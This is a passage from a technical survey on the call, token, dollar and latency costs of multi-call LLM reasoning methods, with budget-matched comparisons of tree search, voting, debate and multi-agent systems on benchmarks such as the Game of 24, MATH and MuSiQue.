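| Total | 11 | 88 | 264 |

The total is 275 calls, or 276 if another call writes out the final answer. Valuations make up 96 per cent of them.

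The controller could make fewer calls by using code to check the last level, where each equation leaves a single number, for 24. This would remove 120 valuation calls and cut the total from 275 to 155. The same puzzle, with the same beam width and depth, can therefore take 36, 60, 155 or 275 calls, depending on the assumptions.

### What counts as a call

Some programming interfaces let a controller send a prompt once and receive several completions. The three valuations of a state all use the same prompt, so the controller could fetch them with one request. The search would then make 99 requests, 11 for proposals and 88 for valuations, but still receive 275 completions. Yao and colleagues' writing task likewise uses 20 completions but only four different prompts.

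Wang, Jain and colleagues count every sample as a separate query, even when the provider charges only once for the samples' shared input. This convention is better for comparing methods because the model has to generate each completion separately.

An evaluator can also judge many states in one call. If one prompt contained all the new states at a level, the Game of 24 search would need only three evaluation calls, or nine with three samples each. Each call would use far more input and output tokens, so the saving would be smaller than the drop in calls suggests.

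Calls vary widely in length. Yao and colleagues' 100 chains for the Game of 24 contained 6,700 tokens, an average of 67 each. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the reasoning model gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics with a limit of 81,920 tokens per response. At the high reasoning setting, 16 per cent of responses reached the limit, each using about as many tokens as 1,200 Game of 24 chains.

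Wang, Jain and colleagues show how counting queries can distort a comparison. They built a method that seemed to beat self-consistency on MATH when both used the same number of queries. But its queries generated many more tokens, and it never beat self-consistency when both used the same number of tokens. They therefore recommend tokens as the main measure, although a developer can often work out the number of queries before running anything.

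### From tokens to money

The price of a call is

c = α₁ · n_I + α₂ · n_O,

where n_I and n_O are the numbers of input and output tokens and α₁ and α₂ are the prices per token. When a provider returns several samples for one prompt, n_I counts the prompt once and n_O includes every sample.

In August 2023, GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, while GPT-3.5 cost $2 per million for both. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* now lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI charges $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, and $0.10 and $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of the three GPT-6 models on its price list.

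Output tokens thus cost five times as much as input tokens for all three current models, compared with twice as much for GPT-4, so the total number of tokens is now a worse guide to cost. An evaluation call that reads 1,000 tokens and writes one word costs about a fifth as much as a proposal call that reads one line and writes 1,000 tokens, though both use nearly the same number of tokens.

### Re-sent context and prompt caching

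A chain of calls pays for the same text repeatedly, because the model keeps nothing between calls. Suppose the first prompt has P tokens and each call adds g tokens to the history. The input of call number i is then P + (i − 1)g, and n calls have a total input of

nP + g · n(n − 1) ÷ 2.

When each prompt includes the output of every earlier call, the repeated text grows with the square of the number of calls. If the first prompt has 5,000 tokens and each call adds 1,000, five calls use 35,000 input tokens in total, ten use 95,000 and twenty use 290,000. The output grows only in proportion to the number of calls, from 5,000 to 10,000 to 20,000 tokens. A controller can limit the input growth by leaving old text out of later prompts, but it may omit something a later call needs.

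Prompt caching makes the repeated text cheaper. The provider stores what the model computed for the beginning of a prompt, and a later call that begins with exactly the same text can reuse it. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes and twice the normal price to store it for an hour. Reading stored text costs a tenth of the normal price on most of its models and a fortieth on Fable 5.2. Storing text for five minutes saves money after one reuse, and storing it for an hour saves money after two.

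For the ten-call chain, each new piece of text enters the cache once, which makes 14,000 tokens at the higher storage price. The other 81,000 input tokens are repeats. At Fable 5.2 prices, and assuming that the model wrote all the added text, the costs are:

| | Without caching | With five-minute caching |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $0.11 | $0.14 |
| Repeated input | $0.65 | $0.02 |
| Output | $0.40 | $0.40 |
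| Total | $1.16 | $0.56 |

Caching removes about four-fifths of the input cost but only half of the total, since it doesn't reduce the cost of output. The controller has to put unchanging text, such as instructions and worked examples, at the start of the prompt and new text at the end, because the cache can't be used for anything after a change. If twenty samples are requested separately at the same moment, they may all miss the cache because no earlier request has filled it.

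### The published costs of tree search

Yao and colleagues published token counts and costs for two of their tasks. The last column below applies the price formula to those counts, using GPT-4's August 2023 prices.

| Task and method | Output tokens | Input tokens | Published cost | Cost by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24, 100 direct answers | 1,800 | 1,000 | $0.13 | $0.14 |
| Game of 24, 100 chains | 6,700 | 2,200 | $0.47 | $0.47 |
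| Game of 24, tree search | 5,500 | 1,400 | $0.74 | $0.37 |
| Writing, direct prompting | 900 | 400 | $0.06 | $0.07 |
| Writing, chain of thought | 900 | 400 | $0.07 | $0.07 |
| Writing, tree search | 4,000 | 2,900 | $0.32 | $0.33 |

In five of the six rows, the published cost is within a cent of the cost calculated from the token counts. For tree search on the Game of 24, the published cost is twice the calculated cost.

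The input figure seems the more likely mistake. Spread over 99 requests, 1,400 tokens would be about 14 each, too few for a prompt with instructions and worked examples. Even with Katz and colleagues' 60 calls, each would have only about 23 tokens. If the true figure were about 13,700, the formula would give $0.74, so a misplaced decimal point could explain the difference. Yao and colleagues do not explain the difference, and the published cost could also be wrong.

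Wang, Jain and colleagues paid $159.87 for the same 100 puzzles, or about $1.60 each. They used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, while Yao and colleagues ran their experiments in May. The two setups could also have differed in the number of candidates per list, the length of the evaluator's answers and the billing of repeated prompts.

The estimates for one game therefore range from $0.37 to $1.60, which is wide enough to change whether tree search or the 100 chains cost less per solved puzzle. The chains solved 49 per cent of the puzzles, at $0.96 per solved puzzle. Tree search costs about $0.50 per solved puzzle by the formula, $1.00 by the published cost and $2.10 by Wang, Jain and colleagues' figures. Depending on the source, that is about half as much as the chains, about the same or more than twice as much. A quoted cost without token counts, prices and a date gives only a rough order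 of magnitude.

Yao and colleagues estimate that tree search generates 5 to 100 times as many tokens as a chain of thought. It generated about 4.4 times as many output tokens as one chain on their writing task and about 82 times as many on the Game of 24. They suggest using fewer tokens by stopping as soon as the search finds a solution and by narrowing the beam when the evaluator labels some thoughts impossible.

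### The same search at current prices

The next table applies current prices to the Game of 24 token counts, with both possible input figures for the tree.

| Method | Input tokens | GPT-4, August 2023 | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chains | 2,200 | $0.47 | $0.29 | $0.0036 |
| Tree search, published input | 1,400 | $0.37 | $0.23 | $0.0029 |
| Tree search, larger input | 13,700 | $0.74 | $0.33 | $0.0041 |

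Input tokens are now cheaper relative to output tokens, so uncertainty about the input count affects the total cost less. With the larger input estimate, tree search cost 57 per cent more than the chains at 2023 prices, but only 15 per cent more under either current price list.

These costs assume that a current model would write as many tokens as GPT-4 did. A reasoning model would usually write more, and the provider charges for its hidden reasoning as output. If each of the 275 completions in the earlier example contained 500 tokens of reasoning, they would add 137,500 output tokens. At Fable 5.2 prices, those tokens would cost $5.50 per puzzle, far more than the original search, even though the price per token is lower.

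### Total work and the critical path

The cost depends mainly on total work, which is the sum of all the calls. The shortest possible wait depends on the critical path, the longest sequence of calls in which each must wait for the previous one. The following comparison of three arrangements assumes that every call takes two seconds.

Twenty samples that take two seconds each add up to 40 seconds of work, but if they run in parallel, they can all finish after two seconds. Counting the votes takes almost no time.

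A five-call chain, such as self-ask on a two-hop question with separate answering calls, involves only ten seconds of work. Each call needs the previous call's result, so the user also waits ten seconds, and adding computers cannot shorten the wait.

The 275 calls counted above for a three-level tree take 550 seconds if they run one at a time. At each level, all the proposals can run in parallel, and then all the valuations can. Three levels therefore need six rounds of two seconds each, so the shortest wait is 12 seconds.

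| Arrangement | Calls | Total work | Shortest wait | Wait with at most 20 calls at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 parallel samples | 20 | 40 s | 2 s | 2 s |
| Five-call chain | 5 | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Three-level tree | 275 | 550 s | 12 s | 34 s |

With unlimited parallel calls, the tree takes two seconds longer than the chain, although it does 55 times as much work. But providers limit how many requests a customer can send, and a developer's own hardware has limits too. If only 20 calls can run at once, 120 valuations take six batches instead of one, and the wait for the tree nearly triples.

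Real calls also vary in duration, and a round lasts as long as its slowest call. If one call in a hundred is unusually slow, a round of 120 valuations has a 70 per cent chance of containing at least one slow call. Self-consistency can often finish without waiting for the slow calls, once one answer has an unbeatable lead. Beam search usually has to wait for them, because it needs every score to choose which states to keep.

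Other search rules have longer critical paths. Depth-first search has to evaluate each state before continuing or backtracking, so a crossword search of 100 steps can take 100 rounds or more. In Monte Carlo tree search, each iteration chooses its path using values that the previous iteration updated. Chen and colleagues' estimate that tree search took 10 to 20 times as long as simpler methods therefore depends partly on how many calls their hardware could run at once.

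Customers can sometimes pay for speed. Anthropic's fast mode makes Fable 5.2 up to 2.5 times faster at twice the price. At best, it would cut the five-call chain from ten seconds to four. Fast mode would also double the cost of the tree, where a higher limit on parallel calls might save more time without raising the price per token.

### Measured calls and runtimes

Wang and Yu (2025) measured both calls and runtimes for *iQUEST*, a method much like self-ask. It answers questions from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between entities. For each hop, one call writes a sub-question and another answers it using facts from the graph. A final call combines the results, so a question with h hops takes 2h + 1 calls.

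Wang and Yu compared it with Think-on-Graph, which also has a model explore the graph step by step but without writing explicit sub-questions. They used GPT-4o for both methods and tested them on 100 questions for each number of hops.

| Hops | Method | Calls by design | Calls measured | Seconds per question | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Think-on-Graph | 2 | 2.32 | 3.41 | 87% |
| 1 | iQUEST | 3 | 3.09 | 4.65 | 88% |
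| 2 | Think-on-Graph | 3 | 2.56 | 3.96 | 72% |
| 2 | iQUEST | 5 | 5.86 | 7.54 | 78% |
| 3 | Think-on-Graph | 4 | 3.88 | 6.03 | 37% |
| 3 | iQUEST | 7 | 7.93 | 10.69 | 46% |

iQUEST's runtime grew almost linearly, by about three seconds per hop, as expected when each hop adds two calls. Accuracy fell sharply with more hops for both methods. iQUEST answered more three-hop questions correctly than the other method but took 77 per cent longer. Each group had 100 questions, so some of its accuracy advantage may be due to chance.

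On the longer questions, iQUEST made about one more call than its design implies, because it sometimes asked more sub-questions than there were hops. In one failure, the question was which child actor had appeared in the film with the soundtrack *Forrest Gump: Original Motion Picture*. The graph lacked the necessary link, and the model wrote seven sub-questions. Most of them reworded the same request, and one asked about an unrelated person's acting roles. Under the design, seven sub-questions would take 15 calls, three times as many as a two-hop question should need.

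Think-on-Graph made fewer calls than its design requires on two-hop and three-hop questions because it often stopped too early, so its low average partly reflected failure. Wang and Yu repeated the comparison using only questions for which both methods found a complete and correct chain of reasoning. On three-hop questions, Think-on-Graph then averaged 4.87 calls and 7.36 seconds, compared with 8.32 calls and 11.04 seconds for iQUEST. Average call counts should be reported with success rates, because a method that gives up quickly will otherwise look efficient.

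### Running branches with a shared prefix

A developer who runs a model on their own hardware can also save computation and memory, because branches of a tree often begin with the same text. A transformer stores intermediate results for every token, called keys and values, which later tokens use. An ordinary server may compute and store the shared text's keys and values separately for every branch, while shared-prefix execution does so once and lets all the branches use them.

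Suppose a problem takes 1,000 tokens and each of five states adds its own two thoughts of 100 tokens each. If the server processes each state separately, it processes 6,000 tokens in total. If the states share a prefix, it can process the problem once and then the ten thoughts, for a total of 2,000 tokens. The total is lower if some states also share their first thought.

Hariri and colleagues cite DEFT as an example of shared-prefix execution, which reduces the computation and memory a server uses to run branches together. They point out that this sharing changes how much computation a tree search needs for a given result. Sharing a prefix also helps with parallel samples, which all start from one prompt. Prompt caching is similar, but it works between separate requests and gives the customer a discount.

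Neither technique helps much unless the branches start with the same text. Game of 24 prompts include the remaining numbers but not the earlier equations, so two branches share only the instructions and examples. Proposal and evaluation prompts also start with different instructions. A developer could let both kinds of call reuse the same prefix by putting the problem and thoughts before the instruction. The model would still have to generate every new thought and score, so the saving is smallest when most of the work is generating output.

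### What a cost report should include

Two papers from 2026 propose rules for making such figures comparable. Hariri and colleagues divide the total cost of a method into generation and evaluation, and evaluation into three parts:

C_total = C_gen + C_signal + C_control + C_decision.

Generation includes discarded attempts and any warm-up samples. Signal includes everything used to score the candidates, such as calls to a judge. Control covers deciding whether to continue, and decision covers choosing the final answer. Choosing the answer can take many comparisons. Comparing every pair takes 190 for 20 candidates and 3,160 for 80.

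All the parts of a total must use the same unit, such as tokens or dollars. Hariri and colleagues want waiting time, throughput and peak memory reported separately, because seconds and tokens can't be added together. They also distinguish two kinds of experiment. Giving several selection rules the same finished answers shows which rule chooses best, but not how much a rule would save by stopping early. Measuring that saving requires running each complete method separately, so that it generates its own answers, and counting all its calls. Discarding weak answers after the model has finished them may improve the result, but it doesn't save any of the tokens used to generate them.

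The rule can be difficult to follow. One of Hariri and colleagues' own charts plots accuracy against the number of candidates, up to 80, but leaves out the computation used by the model that scored them. The caption makes this clear, but a reader cannot tell from the chart whether scoring the candidates was worth the computation.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues propose a similar scheme, the Standardized Compute-Reporting Protocol. It lists four quantities: the computation used by the model that generates the reasoning, the computation used by the evaluator, the cost of verification, and the elapsed time. To compare methods without tying the result to particular hardware, they approximate the total computation for a problem as

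C_total ≈ 2 · P_policy · T_policy + 2 · P_eval · T_eval + C_verify,

where "policy" means the generating model, P is a model's number of parameters and T is its number of tokens. The factor 2 reflects the usual estimate of two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token.

The formula compares computation more fairly than a token count does when the models differ in size. Suppose a proposer with 70 billion parameters processes 2,000 tokens and an evaluator with 7 billion processes 10,000. The evaluator processes five-sixths of the tokens but does only a third of the computation. Wei, Zhang and colleagues find that using roughly 20 to 30 per cent of the computation for evaluation works well across the studies they survey. Counting calls in the Game of 24 example does not show whether it falls within this range, because a call that writes one label takes much less computation than one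 that writes a long chain.

They also recommend plotting performance against computation or reporting the tokens used per solved problem. Yao and colleagues' tree search generated about 7,400 tokens per solved puzzle, while the 100 chains generated nearly 14,000, even though the chains had a perfect checker. These figures leave out input tokens, which are the uncertain part of the tree search's cost.

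The computation formula works for open-weight models, whose parameter counts are public. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the sizes of their current models, so outside researchers cannot use it for Claude or GPT. For those models, the most useful record lists the number of completions, the tokens in each price category, the prices and their date, the measured waiting time, and how many calls ran at once.

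## Comparisons at a matched budget

A new prompting scheme often beats a single chain of thought while making ten or a hundred times as many calls. That result shows that the extra calls helped, but not that their arrangement did, because the same budget could have been used for more independent samples.

In a debate, several calls, usually known as agents, answer the same question, read one another's answers and answer again, and the controller takes a vote at the end. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examines results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025 for 14 combinations of model and test. On average, a single run scored 67.0 per cent, a debate among five agents 71.5 per cent and a plain vote among five independent answers 74.7 per cent. The debate starts with five independent answers, so the controller could have taken the vote then, skipped the rest and scored about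 three points higher.

### What counts as a fair baseline

A baseline can use more or less compute than the method it is compared with, depending on the claim. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, showing that a method is better requires a baseline that uses at least as much compute. A baseline that uses no more compute and scores at least as well, like the five-answer vote above, is enough to show that the method is no better. The method and the baseline must also have the same tools and checkers.

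For a debate with K agents and T rounds, in which each agent reads the other agents' latest answers, the number of independent samples that use the same number of tokens is

k = KT + (T − 1) · K(K − 1) · r,

where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one sample. Suppose five agents debate for three rounds, the question takes 200 tokens and each answer takes 300, so that r = 0.6. The agents make 15 calls and also read 40 answers from earlier rounds. The size of a fair baseline then depends on the unit:

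| Unit | One sample | Whole debate | Equivalent samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Price, if output costs five times as much as input | 1,700 | 37,500 | 22 |
| Total tokens | 500 | 19,500 | 39 |

A comparison with only five samples, one per agent, would give this debate nearly eight times as many tokens as its baseline.

### Seven strategies on equal budgets in 2024

Wang, Jain and colleagues made an early systematic comparison. They allowed each method about 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question and drew 100 questions from each of five datasets: GSM8K, MATH, TheoremQA, CSQA and HotpotQA. Self-consistency used 20 samples. The researchers compared it with five other strategies on these datasets, and with tree-of-thought search on the Game of 24:

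- *Debate* used six agents and three rounds, which makes 18 queries.
- *Reflexion* made up to ten attempts, with a written reflection after each failed one, for a total of 19 queries.
- *Plan-and-solve* prompts the model to write a plan before it solves the problem.
- *Least-to-most* prompting splits the question into simpler ones.
- *Progressive hints* put the model's earlier answers into the next prompt.

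Self-consistency generally beat debate and Reflexion on four of the datasets and roughly matched them on HotpotQA. Reflexion did worst of the three. It beat self-consistency by a wide margin when an answer key was used to decide when to stop, but fell behind when GPT-4 judged the answers instead.

The results for the other three strategies were similar. Plan-and-solve and least-to-most mainly change how the model writes its reasoning chain, so the researchers could also sample them repeatedly and take a vote. Ordinary self-consistency still scored higher in most cases, but plan-and-solve with voting beat it on HotpotQA. Progressive hints did worst. Tests on newer GPT-3.5 and open-weight models mostly confirmed the ranking, although a different prompt sometimes scored higher than the ordinary chain. With 100 questions per dataset, the overall pattern is more reliable than any one small difference.

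### Tree search against 100 chains

The Game of 24 results depend on whether a checker selects the answer. The table below shows the share of puzzles where the method's own chosen answer was correct, and the share where at least one of its answers was correct.

| Model and method | Chosen answer correct | Any answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, tree search, b = 5 | 74% | 76% |
| GPT-4, tree search, b = 1 | 65% | 65% |
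| GPT-4, 100 chains | 17% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5, tree search, b = 5 | 25% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5, 100 chains | 4% | 46% |

With GPT-4, tree search did better on both measures, and even with a beam width of 1, it beat the best of 100 chains. The 100 chains probably used less compute than the wide tree, but Wang, Jain and colleagues report that the simpler methods levelled off early, so more samples would not have closed the gap.

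The researchers conclude that GPT-3.5 does better with self-consistency than with tree search. Their figures support this only if a perfect checker picks the best of the 100 chains, whereas self-consistency takes a vote. When each method had to choose its own answer, tree search scored 25 per cent and self-consistency 4 per cent. Code can check answers in this game, so sampling 100 chains is still the better choice for GPT-3.5 here, but tree search is better when no checker is available.

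A smaller search can also use fewer tokens than ordinary tree-of-thought search. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) reports 81 per cent on the Game of 24 with 15,300 tokens. Its method runs a small search twice and stops as soon as it reaches 24.

### Why voting helps on some questions and hurts on others

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is correct with probability p. With an odd number of samples, n, the vote is correct with probability

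P = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than n/2,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j samples are correct.

| Samples | p = 0.6 | p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 21 | 83% | 17% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

More samples bring the vote closer to certain success when p is above one half, and closer to certain failure when p is below it. Convergence is slow when p is close to one half.

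A dataset contains both kinds of question. If p is 0.6 for 70 per cent of the questions and 0.4 for the rest, accuracy rises from 54 per cent with one sample to 63 per cent with 21 and 69 per cent with 101, but never exceeds 70 per cent. This explains why self-consistency improves smoothly and then levels off. Wang, Jain and colleagues found that accuracy fell with more samples on questions whose correct answer was not the most common one.

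The calculation assumes that the samples are independent. If four of five calls copied the first answer, the vote would be right 60 per cent of the time instead of 68. Debate makes answers less independent because each agent reads the others' answers. Among six GPT-3.5 agents, the diversity of answers fell in every round, while that of independent samples did not. The first round was identical to self-consistency with six samples, and debate fell behind only after that.

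Reading other answers can still help if it corrects more errors than it introduces. Suppose a round of debate corrects 20 per cent of the wrong answers and spoils 10 per cent of the right ones. Agents that start at 50 per cent accuracy gain 10 points and lose 5, so they improve. Agents that start at 75 per cent gain 5 points and lose 7.5. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's version of this model, the break-even point is

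p* = (share of wrong answers corrected) ÷ (share corrected + share of right answers spoiled),

which is 67 per cent here. A stronger model therefore needs a more reliable exchange before debate is worthwhile.

### When search should beat voting

Search can succeed far more often than sampling complete chains on the same budget when correct chains are rare. Suppose a solution takes three steps and the model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time. Only 2.7 per cent of complete chains are then correct, so ten chains, or 30 steps, include at least one correct solution 24 per cent of the time. A search could instead spend the 30 steps on ten candidates for each position. At least one of the ten is right 97.2 per cent of the time, so with a perfect evaluator the search would succeed 92 per cent of the time.

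Scoring the steps also uses part of the budget. If it uses as much as writing them, the same budget covers 20 chains, at least one of which is correct 42 per cent of the time. Search then does better only if the evaluator selects a correct step at least 77 per cent of the time when there is one. This calculation assumes that a perfect checker picks the final answer from the chains. Without one, the chains would need a vote, and an answer that appears in fewer than 3 per cent of them seldom wins.

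If the model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time, 73 per cent of three-step chains are correct. A vote over a modest number of chains is then nearly always right, so search can improve accuracy only a little.

### Search against sampling since 2025

Newer tests have mostly used mathematics and small open-weight models. In *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026) gave each method 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 output tokens per problem. A 7-billion-parameter reward model scored the candidates, and every method returned its highest-scoring answer, so the sampling baseline was best-of-k. The following results are for Llama-3.1-8B on the hardest problems in MATH-500 and on 60 competition problems from AIME 2024 and 2025.

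| Method | MATH-500: 10k | 20k | 30k | AIME: 10k | 20k | 30k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 39.3% | 43.8% | 45.0% | 3.9% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 33.3% | 40.6% | 43.0% | 3.9% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| Budget-guided tree search | 39.3% | 46.5% | 44.3% | 7.2% | 8.3% | 10.6% |

Ordinary tree search did worse than sampling on MATH-500 but better on AIME at the two larger budgets. This is consistent with the argument above, since correct complete answers are rare on AIME. However, the average difference between budget-guided search and sampling is only about two problems.

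The budget-guided version is Miyamoto and colleagues' own method. It multiplies the exploration term in the selection formula by the share of the budget that remains, and increasingly favours deep branches as tokens run out. Ordinary search may open new branches too late to finish them. The budget covers only the tokens of the model that writes the solutions. Tree search usually has a reward model score every step, so counting that computation would probably weaken its results.

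Search and sampling have often performed similarly when using trained step scorers, as in the tests by Cinquin and colleagues described earlier. Joo and Klabjan tested Phi-3.5-mini on MATH-500 with a budget of 64 candidates. Best-of-N solved 65.8 per cent of the problems and ordinary step-guided search solved 66.4 per cent. Search did clearly better, at 70.2 per cent, only when it used their remedy of keeping dissimilar states.

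A simpler kind of beam search uses no separate evaluator and keeps the text to which the model assigns the highest probability. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested it on eight open-weight models with AIME and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Wider beams did not improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. For the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy fell sharply once the beam was wider than two. Probable text is not necessarily correct, so these results are weak evidence about a search that judges the content of each thought.

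Beam search has nevertheless beaten voting on at least one task. *Beam Search, Self-Consistency, and the Limits of Inference-Time Scaling for Grammar-Constrained Text-to-SQL* (2026) compares the two at matched budgets on 1,034 database questions, using small models that can only write grammatically valid queries. One suggested reason is that the grammar removes much of the variety that voting needs. But exploratory runs on parts of the dataset generally favoured voting, so the advantage may not be robust.

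### One call or several agents on multi-hop questions

Multi-hop questions seem well suited to coordination because they divide naturally into parts. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested this on FRAMES and on the four-hop questions in MuSiQue. They used Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Each system had the same cap on thinking tokens, which are the tokens spent on reasoning before the final answer. One call could use the whole allowance, while the multi-agent designs had to divide it:

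- In the *sequential* design, a planner splits the question into ordered steps, and each call passes its result to the next.
- In the *subtask* design, several calls work on separate parts in parallel.
- In the *roles* design, two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all receive the full question.
- In the *debate* design, two calls answer and then criticise each other.
- In the *ensemble* design, several calls answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

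The table gives average accuracy over the four models and two datasets.

| Thinking-token cap | One call | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
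| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

With budgets of 500 thinking tokens or more, a single call had the highest average score, though its lead over debate shrank to less than a point at larger budgets. Most of the multi-agent designs did better with 100 tokens, but that is too few for any of them to reason usefully. The single call also used far fewer thinking tokens than its cap allowed. The cap doesn't count prompts and final answers, which add more tokens when a system makes several calls.

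The averages hide differences between models. On MuSiQue with a cap of 5,000 tokens, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 41.9 per cent with one call, but with debate DeepSeek fell to 35.7 per cent and Gemini rose to 47.0 per cent. Part of Gemini's gain probably came from more thinking, because its single calls tended to stop well short of the cap. When the prompt asked Gemini to compare interpretations of the question before answering, one call reached 45.5 per cent.

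Tran and Kiela explain the general result with the data processing inequality from information theory. If Y is the correct answer, C the full context and M the messages that the calls derive from it, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Messages cannot reveal more about the answer than the context they came from. The inequality guarantees an advantage only for a reader that uses the full context perfectly, and language models do not.

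The researchers therefore deliberately damaged the context. With Qwen3-30B and 1,000 thinking tokens, a single call beat the sequential design when they replaced 30 per cent of the context's tokens with random ones, but lost to it when they replaced 70 per cent. Masking tokens had a similar effect. Adding irrelevant sentences did not change which design won, so a long or cluttered prompt alone is not enough reason to split the work.

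### Debate and mixture-of-agents on general questions

In *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) report the clearest equal-budget result in favour of coordination. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They tried both debate and mixture-of-agents. In mixture-of-agents, several calls answer a question, further layers of calls read all the answers and write improved ones, and a last call combines them. The budget went up to about 20 times the estimated computing time of one chain.

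| Method | Best setting | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 1 sample | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency | 10 samples | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 models, 4 layers | 71.4% |

Self-consistency stopped improving at around ten samples, while mixture-of-agents was still improving at the largest setting. With only 1,000 questions, debate's 1.3-point lead could easily be chance, and the 2.7-point lead for mixture-of-agents is not conclusive either.

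Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found the opposite with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. Debate scored 56.7 per cent with 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 samples scored 58.1 per cent with 13,982. Mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points less than voting with the same number of tokens. Debate ended with all agents agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4 per cent of the questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five independent samples. The results may differ partly because of model size and partly because of the unit used to measure the budget. Agents use many tokens to read one another's answers, and a model processes input much faster than it writes output, so coordination probably compares better when the budget is measured in computing time than in total tokens.

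Other results with small models give little support for coordination. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) reports that voting equals or beats debate at a fixed generation budget and that debate takes 1.6 times as long. In weak systems, voting among different small models without debate scored 10 to 20 points above the system's best member, presumably because different models make different mistakes.

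Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also collected 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies. These scored an average of 4.2 points lower than sampled or budget-matched baselines. Of the 123 that beat a single run, 53 lost their lead when the baseline could sample and vote. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the average does not represent the whole field. In the two studies that enforced an equal resource limit, the deficit was only 1.2 points.

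### Agents that search for information

When an agent uses tools, each extra sample means repeating the searches and reading the results again. Simhadri (2026), in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, measured accuracy and total tokens per question for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The budgets are not equal, but the figures show how each addition changed accuracy and token use.

| Method | HotpotQA | Tokens | GSM8K | Tokens |
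|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 38.3% | 9,162 | 75.7% | 3,720 |
| One run, then a revision call | 39.2% | 12,399 | 85.9% | 4,752 |
| Vote among three runs | 44.4% | 27,846 | 79.2% | 11,434 |
| Three runs combined by another call | 42.8% | 35,398 | 87.7% | 13,945 |
| Reflexion, stopped by an answer key | 46.0% | 46,567 | 84.7% | 5,676 |

On GSM8K, one revision call beat a vote among three runs while using less than half the tokens, so two dependent calls can be a better use of tokens than three independent runs. Some of that gain may come from repairing errors that the tool format caused, since GPT-4 had already solved 86 per cent of a GSM8K sample with a plain chain of thought in 2023. On HotpotQA, the revision call could not search again and added less than a point. Simhadri describes voting there as more expensive than Reflexion, but voting used 40 per cent fewer tokens. Reflexion's accuracy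 and token count are also both better than a user would get, because its retries stopped with the help of an answer key, which a user does not have.

### Split information and long tasks

If all agents receive the same prompt, their messages add computation but no new information about the answer. If each agent receives only part of the evidence, they can share it by communicating but not by voting. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a four-choice puzzle in which the clues that all five agents shared pointed to a wrong answer, and the remaining clues were divided among them. Debate solved 18.2 per cent of the puzzles, and a vote among 30 calls, which together used nearly as many tokens, solved 1 per cent. Both did worse than random guessing, while a single call that was given all the clues solved 92.5 per cent with 777 tokens. When the evidence fits into one prompt, debate and voting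 should therefore be compared with a single call that receives all of it.

Long projects may benefit more from dividing the work. *AgentRadio* (2026) compares four coordinated agents with six independent runs, of which only the best counts. With Claude Opus 4.6, the coordinated agents completed 62.1 per cent of the tasks at $19.45 each, and the six runs completed 37.9 per cent at $17.76. With a DeepSeek model, coordination added 19.4 points at slightly lower cost. Splitting the work without the coordination scheme did no better than the six runs but cost less than a third as much. A single agent using the newer Opus 4.8 completed 57.2 per cent, less than the four coordinated Opus 4.6 agents.

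## How errors and omissions pass from one call to the next

A comparison at a matched budget shows whether dividing a task among several calls improved the results, but not where the failed attempts went wrong. A call that builds on the previous call's output can carry over a mistake from it. It can also lack information that an earlier call left out, even if every call followed its prompt exactly. An omission is harder to notice than a mistake because a message that leaves something out can still be entirely true.

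### The simplest model of accumulating errors

Suppose a task takes n steps, each step is right with probability p, and the answer is right only if every step is. The chance of success is then pⁿ. A five-step task with 95 per cent accuracy per step succeeds about 77 per cent of the time, and a hundred-step task with 99 per cent accuracy per step succeeds only about 37 per cent of the time.

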